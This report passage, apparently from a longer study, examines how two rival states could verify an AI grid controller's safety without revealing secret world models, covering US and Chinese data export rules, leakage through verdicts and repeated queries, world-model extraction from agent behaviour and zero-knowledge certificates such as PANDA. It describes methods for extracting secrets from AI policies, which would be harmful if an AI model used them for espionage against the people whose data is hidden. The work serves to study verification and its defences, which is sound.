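In the United States, the rule that seems closest to the problem covers little of it. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes the programme the rule created as "effectively export controls" on sensitive data. The main restrictions took effect in April 2025 and the rest in October. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the whole rule was in force. It applies to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and a wilful violation can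 bring up to 20 years in prison.

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), protects data about people, such as health records of more than 10,000 Americans or genomes of more than 100. It also covers any data that locates a person or device to within 1,000 metres at a listed sensitive government site. It excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it would not cover the route of a buried power line or the list of nine substations.

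A model of how people behave during an epidemic might fall under the rule if it contained the health records. Removing the names or encrypting the records would make no difference. In one of the rule's examples, a company sells foreign buyers access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set, and this counts as a sale of the data itself. A learned simulator that could reproduce such data would probably count too.

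Even then, the rule would not stop the US government from sharing a model. It covers commercial dealings such as sales, supply contracts, employment and investment, and exempts the official business of the government and its contractors. Secrecy laws and export controls are more serious obstacles to sharing military material, but American law leaves much other data unprotected. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, complains that American firms sell specially built AI training data to Chinese laboratories while policymakers ignore the trade.

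According to Linklaters' *China guidelines on data classification and important data identification*, China's national standard defines "important data" as data from particular sectors, groups or areas whose leak, alteration or destruction may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. The standard lists 17 categories of factors to consider. Precision and scale also matter, according to China Briefing's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*, so a detailed world model is more likely to qualify than a rough one.

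This definition covers most of the secrets described above, so it matches the secrecy cost much more closely than the American list of personal records does. MLex's *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025) reports that the industrial guidelines include supply chains and economic operations. Rules for the car industry followed in February 2026, and Cheng's *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (2026) reports that they list 51 types of important data.

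Companies can find it hard to tell whether a dataset qualifies as important data. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the official catalogues as "spotty", with no single list that settles the question. According to AmCham China, a company is not penalised merely for failing to identify important data if no rules exist for its sector and the authorities have not notified it. An operator that modelled a national grid could hardly rely on that, because a leak of the model would plainly endanger the economy.

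Important data may leave China only after passing a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A Chinese company therefore could not lawfully give a detailed grid model to an American verifier on its own initiative. If China's leaders wanted to share the model under a treaty, the regulator would probably not block it, though state secrets come under a separate law.

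## What leaks when the model itself stays hidden

A state can keep its world model secret and tell the rival only whether the policy passed. This avoids most of the secrecy cost, but the rival can still learn about the model from the verdict, any further verdicts it requests, and the policy itself if the rival is allowed to inspect it. *Leakage* is whatever the rival can infer in these ways.

### What one verdict gives away

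In the grid example, the rival knows how likely a long blackout would be with each kind of backup: 0.2% a year with the buried line, 0.5% with the battery store, 0.8% with mobile generators and 2% with nothing. It then receives a convincing certificate that the policy meets the 1% limit, and it can reason as follows:

1. The policy meets the limit only if the grid has some backup.
2. The policy meets the limit.
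3. So the grid has some backup.

The rival can't tell which kind of backup exists, but it has learned a secret fact, and no cryptography could have prevented this. The argument applies whether the rival came to believe the second step through a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector's word or a computer in a sealed room.

Cryptographic privacy guarantees don't cover what the verdict reveals. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* defines privacy as parties learning "their output and nothing else", and here the output is the verdict. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) notes that such guarantees don't help when the desired output itself reveals private data. A published certificate can leak even more than the verdict. In the extreme case described in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), only one possible system fits the certificate.

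The leak disappears only if the first step of the argument is false. If the AI could contain 90% of faults without a backup, instead of 80%, it would pass in all four cases and the rival would learn nothing about the backup. The leak shrinks if the rival has to consider other possible explanations for a pass, such as good repair crews or low demand.

A failure can reveal more than a pass. If the rival thinks the four cases equally likely, a pass rules out one of them and gives the rival $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.4$ bits of information. A failure rules out three, which gives the rival 2 bits and shows that the grid has no backup. An owner without a backup would rather not run the check, but if owners with a backup always agree to it, a refusal reveals nearly as much as a failure.

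Results more detailed than pass or fail reveal even more. If the check reported the risk itself, 0.2%, the rival would identify the buried line at once. Joint statistics are no safer when only two parties contribute. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) studied a secure computation of average salaries and found that people were better protected when more of them contributed. If two states computed the average of their fuel reserves, each could work out the other's reserves from the average and its own figure.

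### Repeated questions

After the first pass, the rival might ask whether the policy also meets stricter limits. It would have a legitimate reason to ask, since a lower risk of blackouts is better.

| Limit | Verdict | Backups still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pass | Buried line, battery store, mobile generators |
| 0.6% | Pass | Buried line, battery store |
| 0.3% | Pass | Buried line |

Each verdict reveals little, but together they identify the buried line. *McFIL* (2023) describes the same effect in a classic cryptography problem, in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. If each fortune is a 32-bit number, one secure comparison reveals about one bit of the other's fortune. But a millionaire who can repeat the comparison with a different number each time can halve the remaining range at every step and learn the other's exact fortune after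 32 rounds, even though the protocol stays secure throughout.

A series of $k$ yes-or-no verdicts leaks at most $k$ bits, because it has at most $2^k$ possible outcomes. Since $2^{16}$ is 65,536, sixteen well-chosen verdicts could single out one of the 55,000 American substations, but they could not reveal a map of the whole grid.

### Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied what a long series of inexact answers reveals in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their database is a list of $n$ secret bits, $d_1, \dots, d_n$. In a grid, $d_i$ could be 1 if there is a hidden backup line at site $i$ and 0 if there isn't. The attacker picks any set $q$ of sites and asks how many of them have a line. The answer $a(q)$ may be wrong, but never by more than $E$:

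$$\Big|\,a(q) - \sum_{i \in q} d_i\,\Big| \le E.$$

If the attacker can ask about all $2^n$ sets, it can reconstruct the list with at most $4E$ mistakes by finding any list whose counts are all within $E$ of the answers. Suppose such a list were wrong at more than $4E$ sites. Then at more than $2E$ of them the mistakes would go the same way, for instance by showing a line where none exists. In that example, the set of just those sites has a true count of 0, but the attacker's list gives a count of more than $2E$. No answer can be within $E$ of both, so the list can't fit every answer.

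Nobody could ask $2^n$ questions about a large database, so the more important result concerns an attacker whose number of questions grows only polynomially with $n$. This attacker can still recover all but a small fraction of the bits if $E$ is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), this version became famous as the database reconstruction theorem. With 10,000 possible sites, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so letting each answer be wrong by two or three lines would give the owner little protection against a persistent questioner.

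The attack also works in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes its use against Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about private records. The attack's accuracy depended on the size of the database, the amount of noise and the number of questions. In its original form, the attack also required a complete list of the identifiers in the database, much as a rival would need a list of possible sites.

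A rival can use several safety verdicts to estimate how many backup lines a region has. If each line lowers the region's blackout risk by a known amount, the rival can request verdicts at stricter and stricter risk limits, then work out roughly how many lines there are from the strictest limit the region meets. The rival could then ask about other, overlapping regions.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can ask about any set it likes, whereas two states would have to agree on each specification. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the same published statistics may fit many different databases, so an attacker can't always tell which is the real one. The theorem is a good reason not to let the rival keep choosing new questions, but it doesn't show that a handful of agreed verdicts would expose a grid.

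### Query budgets

Dinur and Nissim also proved that an owner can protect the database by adding noise that grows roughly with $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of answers. Four times as many answers need twice as much noise. If the owner fixes the number of answers in advance, a fixed amount of noise is enough. This is the idea behind a *query budget*, a limit on the total number of questions the rival may ask.

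A budget for noisy answers suits a census better than a safety certificate. Noise can turn a fail into a pass, so the states would need a margin below the 1% limit to be sure of meeting it. If the owner renews the certificate every week, it uses 52 answers a year, and the budget may run out while the AI system is still running. The owner can't safely start a new budget unless the secrets have changed. The rival can also combine the answers with what its spies and allies already know.

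A limit on the number of questions also ignores how much each one could reveal. A single pass at 0.3% identifies the buried line. The states would have to review each question as well as limit the total.

### Traces of the model in the policy

An AI policy that learned to run a grid with a buried line will act as though the line is there. A rival with a copy of the policy could simulate a fault at each substation and watch which switches it operates. If the policy keeps sending power through a switch that appears on no public map, the rival would know roughly where to look for the line.

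Pan, Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019). They trained agents to navigate 20 floor plans, each a 7-by-7 grid of squares, and then tried to recover the plans by querying the agents. Their program generated candidate plans, trained an agent on each and kept the plans whose agents behaved most like the target. It recovered 95.83% of the squares correctly on average for agents that choose actions at random from learned probabilities, and 89.55% for agents that always choose the same action in the same situation. Guessing plans at random and keeping the best match gave 68.55% and 61.31%.

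The attackers had a lot of help because they knew the agent's goal, its possible actions, and that every wall was one square thick. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that several worlds can explain the same behaviour, so exact recovery is impossible in general.

Their other experiment is closer to the grid example, because the attacker started with a short list of possibilities. The attacker trained "shadow" policies for each possibility and learned to recognise the differences in how they performed. In a car-racing simulator with five possible sets of road conditions, this identified the right set 94.3% of the time. A rival that wanted to know which of four backups a grid has could train policies for all four and compare them with the real policy.

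### What Richens and colleagues proved

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; conference title *General agents need world models*) proved that some policies must contain a model of their surroundings. The theorem covers agents that accept many different goals, including sequences of up to $n$ steps, and whose chance of success at each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

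To recover the probability $P$ that an action has a certain result, the questioner sets the agent an either-or goal. The agent can aim for the result to occur at most $k$ times in, say, 100 attempts, or for it to occur more than $k$ times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent picks the likelier option. The questioner repeats this for different values of $k$ and notes where the choice changes. If it changes around $k=2$, then $P$ is about 2%. The error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

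$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose that switching to a hidden backup fails 2% of the time and that $\delta$ is 0.1. For goals of 101 steps, the error bound is about 2.1 percentage points, which is too loose to distinguish a 2% failure rate from 5%. For goals of 10,001 steps, it is about 0.2 points, which is tight enough. More capable agents can handle longer goals, so they reveal more accurate models.

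The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent never acts at random. Even under these assumptions, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The method needs only the agent's choices, so keeping the neural network's weights private doesn't prevent extraction. The paper presents this as good news for safety, because developers could extract a world model from an AI system they don't understand,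 but a rival could also use the method for espionage.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions and can't observe everything. Randomising a policy therefore makes the estimates less accurate but does not remove the leak. The extension requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. An agent whose goals refer only to its sensor readings may not need to know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that do well on average but not necessarily on every goal.

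In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the original assumption is unrealistic. They prove that any imperfect agent of a common kind must do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently long goal. An agent's behaviour reveals accurate probabilities only for the parts of the world that it has mastered. Elsewhere, a wrong model can fit the behaviour just as well. Their method for finding the mastered parts requires the true probabilities, which a rival wouldn't have, so the rival would not know which of its estimates to trust. But Lu and colleagues expect agents to master the few bottlenecks on which success depends, and in a grid those may be what an attacker wants to find.

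Access to an agent's internals can make its world model easier to recover. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The team used the agents' *Q-values*, internal estimates of how much reward each action will bring, to recover a very accurate model of how the arm moves, even though the Q-values were fairly inaccurate. New policies trained only inside the recovered model were almost optimal at reaching target speeds, a task the original agents had never practised. The team have not tested the method on very large environments, and it does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings.

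All these experiments used small simulated worlds. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers general agents, so it doesn't apply to a grid controller with one fixed job, though an attack like Pan and colleagues' might work on it. The theorem is more worrying for a policy that acts across the world for decades and has to pursue many different goals.

A rival has good reason to ask for a copy of the policy, because a certificate covers one particular policy and the rival wants to know that the owner is running it. But once the rival has a copy, no query budget applies. It can query the policy millions of times in private, using each answer to choose the next query. If the policy contains part of the model, the rival gets that part too.

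### Counterexamples

When a policy fails, a verifier can often produce a *counterexample*, a possible sequence of events leading from the starting state to the forbidden outcome. Engineers value these highly. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) quotes Edmund Clarke, a pioneer of this verification method, as saying that some people use it just for the counterexamples.

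A counterexample for a grid might begin with a fault at a particular substation on a winter evening. The AI moves the load to two other lines, one of them overheats and switches off, and the region loses power 40 minutes later. The engineers need this sequence of events to repair the policy, but it would also serve as a plan of attack.

If the grid and the AI belong to the same state, its engineers can find and fix such failures before the rival sees anything. But if the rival's AI has to be safe for the owner's grid, the rival's engineers need to know why their policy failed, and the explanation is part of the owner's secret model. If the owner reports only that the policy failed, the engineers have to guess at a repair and submit a new version. They can learn more about the model from each result, and a dishonest rival could test for a particular weakness by submitting a policy designed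 to fail only if that weakness exists.

### Defences and their price

If the states fix all their questions in advance and follow the protocol for private joint reasoning in *BlindStep* (2026), the total leakage is what the separate runs reveal, taken together. Each run reveals its permitted outputs and some technical details, such as its public settings and whether the data exceeded the space allotted to it. Questions that depend on earlier answers need a separate analysis, and they can reveal far more. For example, if a rival compares a secret number with 32 limits fixed beforehand, it learns only which of 33 intervals the number lies in. If it can choose each limit after seeing the previous answer, it can identify one value among more than four billion.

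A list of questions fixed in advance can still leak secrets. Limits of 1%, 0.6% and 0.3% identify the buried line even if the states agreed on them years before, and Dinur and Nissim's polynomial attack can use randomly chosen sets that the attacker writes down at the start. The owner should therefore work out what every possible combination of answers would reveal before it agrees to the list. Fixing the list also means that the states can't ask about a new danger, or a policy that engineers repaired after it failed, without reopening the agreement.

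Looser limits reveal less because more of the possible worlds satisfy them. A pass at 1% leaves three kinds of backup possible, while a pass at 0.3% leaves one. But the 1% limit guarantees the rival less, since it allows more than three times the risk. A 2% limit would reveal nothing about the backup and would be a poor guarantee, because even a grid without a backup would pass.

The owner can keep the policy from leaking secrets by training it only on data the owner is willing to share. The rival then can't extract secrets that were left out of the training, however many questions it asks. But the policy may perform worse. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, measured this loss for a related defence, in which the owner adds noise to the model before computing the policy. The loss, which they call the "cost of privacy", rises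 with the strength of the protection.

A better option may be a policy that reads the secret facts from live sensors. Pan and colleagues suggest that recovering a floor plan from an agent's policy becomes almost impossible if the agent learns to plan in any building instead of memorising one. A grid controller could likewise learn to use whatever backup its sensors report, so the owner could hand over the controller without the sensor data. Training it for many grids would cost more, and its certificate would still depend on this grid's backup.

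If the AI is trained only on shareable data, the rival learns less from its policy but may learn more from the certificate. Suppose this training doubles the AI's failure rate with every kind of backup. The yearly risk becomes 0.4% with the buried line, 1% with the battery store and 1.6% with mobile generators. A pass at the 1% limit now rules out the generators as well.

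## Proving that a policy is safe without showing the world model

If the owner of a world model shares only the verdict, the rival needs a reason to believe it. A *zero-knowledge proof* can provide one without revealing anything else. In the grid example, the owner is the prover and the rival is the verifier. The statement being proved is that the policy keeps the risk of a long blackout below the limit in a model the rival never sees.

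### Commitments

The rival first needs to know that the owner has settled on one model. The owner can show this with a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that fixes hidden data. To make one, the owner can run the world model file $M$ and a long random number $r$ through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string. The owner publishes the string, $c = \mathrm{Com}(M; r)$, and keeps $M$ and $r$ secret.

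A good commitment is *binding*, meaning the owner can't find a different model that gives the same string, and *hiding*, meaning the string reveals nothing about the model. Hiding depends on the random number $r$. The rival knows the grid has one of only four kinds of backup, so without $r$ it could write out four models, hash each one and see which matched. With $r$, it would also have to guess a number hundreds of digits long.

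The commitment also ensures that separate proofs use the same world model. Without it, the owner could prove that the policy meets one specification in a model with large fuel reserves and the next in a model with small ones.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A colouring puzzle illustrates the method. Given a set of points, some of them joined by links, the prover knows a way to colour every point red, green or blue so that no two linked points share a colour. The prover wants to prove that they know such a colouring without revealing it.

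1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for instance by turning all the red points blue and all the blue points red, and commits to the new colour of each point.
2. The verifier picks one link at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that link, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat the process many times, with a new shuffle each time.

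A prover who knows a valid colouring always passes, a property called *completeness*. *Soundness* means that a cheat almost always fails. If no valid colouring exists, at least one link joins two points of the same colour. With ten links, the verifier has at least a 10% chance of finding such a link in each round, so a cheat's chance of surviving 100 rounds is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

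The third property is *zero knowledge*. In each round the verifier sees two different colours in random order, which it could have made up by itself. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the formal definition, which requires an efficient program called a *simulator*. The simulator is given only the public statement, yet it produces fake records of the conversation that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier therefore can't work out anything from the real conversation that it couldn't have worked out from a fake.

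Many other problems can be translated into colouring puzzles. In *Proofs That Yield Nothing but Their Validity* (1991), Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used such translations to show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every statement with quickly checkable evidence has a zero-knowledge proof. A safety certificate is evidence of this kind, because a small program can check it.

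Modern systems are far more efficient than the puzzle, and many need only one message. The prover hashes its own commitments and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choices. The owner of a grid could therefore publish a single proof and answer no further questions.

The theorem covers only statements that computation alone can settle, such as whether a policy is safe in a given model. A proof of that doesn't show that the model matches the actual grid, which depends on measurements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that, in a standard idealised setting, zero-knowledge proofs do not exist for all computations that consult an outside source, such as a physical experiment or a human judge. They do exist if the source cryptographically signs each answer.

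### The claim to prove

The owner wants to prove the following: "I know a model $M$ matching this commitment, and policy $\pi$ meets specification $\varphi$ in $M$." If $v$ is the certificate, the owner has to know $M$, $r$ and $v$ such that

$$\mathrm{Com}(M; r) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Check}(M, \pi, \varphi, v) = \text{accept}.$$

The word "know" is necessary. A hash is much shorter than a model, so a great many files share each hash, and some of them probably describe a safe grid. Proving only that such a file exists would therefore mean nothing. The owner has to prove that it has one, and binding ensures that it can't also have a different file with the same hash.

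The specification is public. The policy can be public too, but a rival with a copy could query it for traces of the world model, so the owner may prefer to keep the policy secret and publish only a cryptographic commitment to it, as with the world model.

### A certificate for a four-state grid

The closest existing work to this claim is *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, by Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe, Jacob Swales and Xiao Yang, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped to fund. *Model checking* is a way of proving that every possible run of a system meets a specification. Earlier zero-knowledge methods could hide the proof of a public theorem, and this one also hides the system that the theorem is about. The specification and the certificate are public, while the system's starting states and the steps it can take between states are secret.

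The certificate is a *ranking function* $V$, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. In a simplified example, a grid has one fault and no probabilities, and the specification is that no long blackout ever happens and that full power eventually returns for good.

| State | Ranking $V$ | Secret next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 2 | Switching |
| Switching to backup | 1 | Restored |
| Restored | 0 | Restored |
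| Blackout | ∞ | Blackout |

The ranking is a valid certificate if the secret system obeys three rules:

- **Start:** the system starts only in states with a finite number.
- **Step:** no step from a finite number leads to a higher one.
- **Progress:** every step from a state without full power lowers the number, if that number is finite.

This grid starts in Fault, and its number goes from 2 to 1 to 0 and then stays at 0, so it obeys all three rules. The start and step rules keep the number finite in every run, so no run can reach Blackout, whose number is infinite. The progress rule ensures that full power returns within two steps, because a whole number that starts at 2 can fall at most twice before reaching 0.

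Suppose instead that the AI could move back and forth between Fault and Switching forever. The number would have to fall with each move, yet have the same value whenever the AI returned to Fault. That is impossible, so the owner of such a grid could not produce a certificate. The full method also pairs each state with a state of a small automaton that detects violations, which lets it handle much more complicated specifications.

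### Checking the rules without seeing the steps

The team built two schemes. The *explicit-state scheme* covers every possible step between states, which for four states means 16 ordered pairs. Anyone can use the public ranking to work out which steps would break a rule. Eight steps are forbidden: those from Fault to Fault or Blackout, and every step from Switching or Restored except the one to Restored. Blackout is the only forbidden starting state. The owner has to prove that none of its secret steps is one of the eight.

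It does so by turning the steps into a polynomial. Each of the 16 pairs gets its own number, and the owner builds a polynomial $p$ that equals 1 at the numbers of the real steps and 0 at all the others. The owner commits to $p$ and proves that it is zero at the eight forbidden numbers $e_1, \dots, e_8$. This is true exactly when some polynomial $q$ satisfies

$$p(x) = q(x)\,(x-e_1)(x-e_2)\cdots(x-e_8).$$

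The verifier checks the equation in encrypted form at one point, $\tau$, whose value nobody knows. A false equation would almost certainly fail there. The proof is two short values, however many states the system has. The work of producing the proof grows with the number of pairs, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples that work.

Anyone who learned $\tau$ could forge proofs, so whoever generates it must then destroy it. Berrang's team assumes an honest setup, such as a ceremony in which several parties each contribute a random share. Two rivals could hold such a ceremony together, and the verifying state could rely on the result as long as it had destroyed its own share. *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains that another family of proofs, zk-STARKs, avoids the problem by using public randomness.

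The *symbolic scheme* works, without listing the states, on systems described by rules about whole-number variables in which every condition is a linear inequality. Suppose a secret rule keeps the load $x$ on a line at or below 70 megawatts, and any load of 100 or more would violate the certificate. A violation would need $x \le 70$ and $-x \le -100$ at once. Adding the two gives $0 \le -30$, which is impossible, so no violation can occur.

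With a longer list of inequalities, the owner may need to multiply each one by a non-negative number before they add up to a contradiction. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem from 1902, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities have no solution. The owner keeps the 70 and the multipliers secret and proves only that the sum is contradictory.

This requires commitments that allow arithmetic. A *Pedersen commitment* to a number $v$ has the form $g^v h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers:

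$$g^{v_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{v_2}h^{r_2} = g^{v_1+v_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

Every possible $v$ matches a given commitment for some value of $r$, so even unlimited computing power could not recover $v$ from the commitment alone. That matters for a secret such as the route of a power line, which may stay accurate for 30 years.

A realistic system produces thousands of these conditions. The team combines them into one by adding them up with random weights, a technique called *folding*. If even one condition is false, the combined condition will also be false for all but a tiny fraction of possible weights.

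### What the prototype can handle

Within a two-hour limit on one rented server, the explicit-state scheme handled about $2^{12}$ states (roughly 4,000) and the symbolic scheme about $2^{21}$ (roughly 2 million). The table gives times for two versions of a model of DHCP, the protocol computers use to request a network address. The specification was that the computer eventually either gets an address or gives up.

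| Size of the model | Scheme | Preparation | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,600 states | Explicit-state | 34 minutes | 1 minute | 38 seconds |
| About 3,600 states | Symbolic | 47 seconds | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |
| About 2 million states | Explicit-state | Out of reach | – | – |
| About 2 million states | Symbolic | 47 seconds | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |

The symbolic scheme took as long for 3,600 states as for 2 million, because its workload depends on the number of conditions and both versions have 2,847. It can still fail on a model with few states. When the team modelled five programs taking turns on a processor, the system had about 1,200 states but 38,427 conditions, and the symbolic prover ran out of memory. The explicit-state prover took 12 seconds, after 33 minutes spent listing forbidden steps.

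For a national grid, the number of rules matters more than the number of states. Suppose a model had one rule for each of the 55,000 American substations, a ranking function in ten pieces and an automaton with three transitions. The team's formula gives at least $55{,}000 \times 10^2 \times 3$, or 16.5 million, conditions. That is 1,200 times the largest set the symbolic prover completed, which took 68 minutes. If the time grew in proportion, the proof would take about eight weeks on the same server. A government could afford many more servers, but a real grid would probably need a far more complex ranking function, and somebody would have to find it before any cryptography began.

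### What the public parts give away

The proof and the commitment reveal nothing about the secret system, but the rival also sees the specification and the certificate. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* leaves the user to choose a specification and certificate that are safe to publish. The four-state grid comes close to the worst case, in which only one system fits both. If every state leads somewhere, the published ranking shows that Switching can lead only to Restored. The rival still can't tell whether a fault leads to Switching, directly to Restored, or sometimes to each.

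The numbers also reveal how quickly full power returns. If a step lasts ten minutes, a ranking of 2 for Fault means that full power returns within 20 minutes. The owner can hide this by publishing 20 and 10 in place of 2 and 1. All three rules still hold, but the rival can then conclude only that full power returns within 200 minutes.

The list of states is also public in the explicit-state scheme. A state named "buried line carries the load" would reveal the secret before the proof began, unless the list also had states for batteries and generators. Even then, if only the buried-line state had a finite number, the rival would know that the grid never used the other two. The owner could avoid this by giving all three states the number 1, since the rules constrain only the steps in the owner's system.

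In a four-state system, an engineer can spot these leaks by eye. For larger systems, the team says that designing specifications and certificates to limit such leakage is an open problem. It also notes that how long it takes to generate a certificate may depend on the secret system, so the owner should not let the rival time the work.

### PANDA and the limits of proofs about a network

The four-state grid contains no neural network, but most AI policies are neural networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) describes PANDA, a system for proving facts about a network while keeping its weights secret. It is mainly used to prove *local robustness*, which means that every input close enough to a given input gets the same classification. A grid controller would be locally robust at a particular set of sensor readings if small errors in those readings never changed which switch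 it operates.

PANDA builds on CROWN, an established method that bounds each artificial neuron's output between two straight lines. A common kind of neuron, the ReLU, outputs 0 for a negative input $z$ and passes a positive one through unchanged. If $z$ is between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0 and the line $\tfrac{3}{4}(z+1)$. CROWN combines these lines layer by layer to bound the network's final output for every input in the range. The owner runs CROWN in private, commits to the weights and intermediate results, and proves that each arithmetic step is correct.

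Some neurons have smooth, S-shaped responses, and the bounding lines must enclose that curve at infinitely many points. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for each line, it is enough to check the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve runs parallel to the line.

Generating proofs for an image classifier with 2.9 million weights took about 226 seconds on a single processor core, and checking them took less than 10 seconds. With S-shaped activation functions, generating proofs took about five and a half minutes. An earlier system, FairProof, handled networks of around 100 weights.

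These times come from code that uses versions of the cryptographic components that do not hide the weights, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using it to protect confidential models. They expect versions that hide the weights to slow the prover by only a small constant factor. The proofs apply to a copy of the network with rounded numbers, and the team has tested the effect of rounding but has not proved a limit on it. The network's architecture is public, although the owner could disguise it with dummy layers.

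Each robustness proof covers only inputs close to one given input. Covering a million sets of sensor readings at 226 seconds each would take about seven years on one core, though the work is easy to split across many cores. PANDA can also prove linear limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs, such as that a controller never commands more than a certain load. But these proofs concern only the network, so without a model of the grid they can't establish that the grid will keep supplying power.

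*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results by having two parties compute jointly, which also hides the input. Its privacy guarantee depends on both parties following the protocol, which two hostile states would be unwise to assume.

### Linking the proof to the policy in use

If the policy is secret, a rival needs assurance that the policy proved safe is the one running the grid. The owner can give this assurance with proofs of *inference*, by committing to a network and then proving, for each output, that the committed network produced it. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues did this in *DeepProve* (2026) for the small language models GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at about 174 and 86 tokens (word fragments) a minute respectively.

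Progress since then has been quick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November and suggested that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times compared with running the model normally. A grid controller would be much smaller than such a model, so proving its outputs this way might be practical.

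An inference proof shows which network chose an action, but not whether the action was safe. Combined with a safety proof about the same committed network, it could let the owner avoid handing over a copy of the policy.

### What a national-scale model would add

Real specifications usually allow a small risk, whereas *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* proves that something never happens. Certificates for probabilities exist outside cryptography. One kind, a *supermartingale*, gives each state a non-negative number, which must be at least 1 for Blackout. The average number after a step must never be higher than the number before it. The chance of ever reaching Blackout is then at most the starting state's number.

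In the grid example, the owner could give 0.01 to the start of the year, 0.1 to a fault, 0 to a year that ends safely and 1 to a blackout. A fault has a 10% chance of occurring, and the AI fails to contain it 2% of the time, so the owner has to show that

$$0.10 \times 0.1 + 0.90 \times 0 \le 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0 \le 0.1.$$

Both hold, so the yearly risk is at most 1%. The only secret number is the 2% failure rate. The owner could commit to it and use a *range proof*, which the symbolic scheme already includes, to show that the rate is no more than 10%. The rival would learn only that bound. Berrang's team expects its approach to extend to probabilities in principle but has not built such a version.

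The team's systems already cover some Knightian uncertainty, because they can have several possible next steps with no probabilities attached, and the proof has to hold for all of them. A national model would also need uncertain probabilities. If the owner knew only that the failure rate lay between 2% and 8%, it could check the inequality at both endpoints, because the average changes linearly between them. With 30 independent unknowns in one inequality, there would be $2^{30}$ combinations of endpoints, more than a billion, so the proof would need a shortcut such as Farkas' lemma.

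Continuous dynamics are harder to certify because temperatures and power flows vary smoothly, so a certificate has to hold at infinitely many points. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) defines a *barrier certificate* as a function that is at most zero wherever the system can start, is positive wherever the system is unsafe, and never increases as the system runs. Suppose a power line starts at 70°C or less, its temperature changes from $T$ to $0.8T + 15$ each minute, and it sags dangerously above 90°C. The function $B(T) = \max(T-80,\,0)$ meets all three conditions, so the line never exceeds 90°C.

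Proving safety is easy for one line with a simple rule, but a grid has thousands of interacting quantities, and the symbolic scheme can't directly handle the nonlinear equations for alternating current. Cryptographic proofs also work with whole numbers, so the owner would have to show that rounding never makes an unsafe system look safe. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* leaves continuous systems to future work because they need more general cryptography. PANDA's four-point check solves the problem for one family of curves inside a neural network.

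A policy in operation combines all these difficulties, because the network's output changes the grid and the changed grid supplies the network's next input. The certificate has to hold around this whole loop. PANDA might be used to bound the controller's output in each region of states, and a ranking function to show that every output within those bounds leads to a safer state. None of the systems described here does this with a hidden model.

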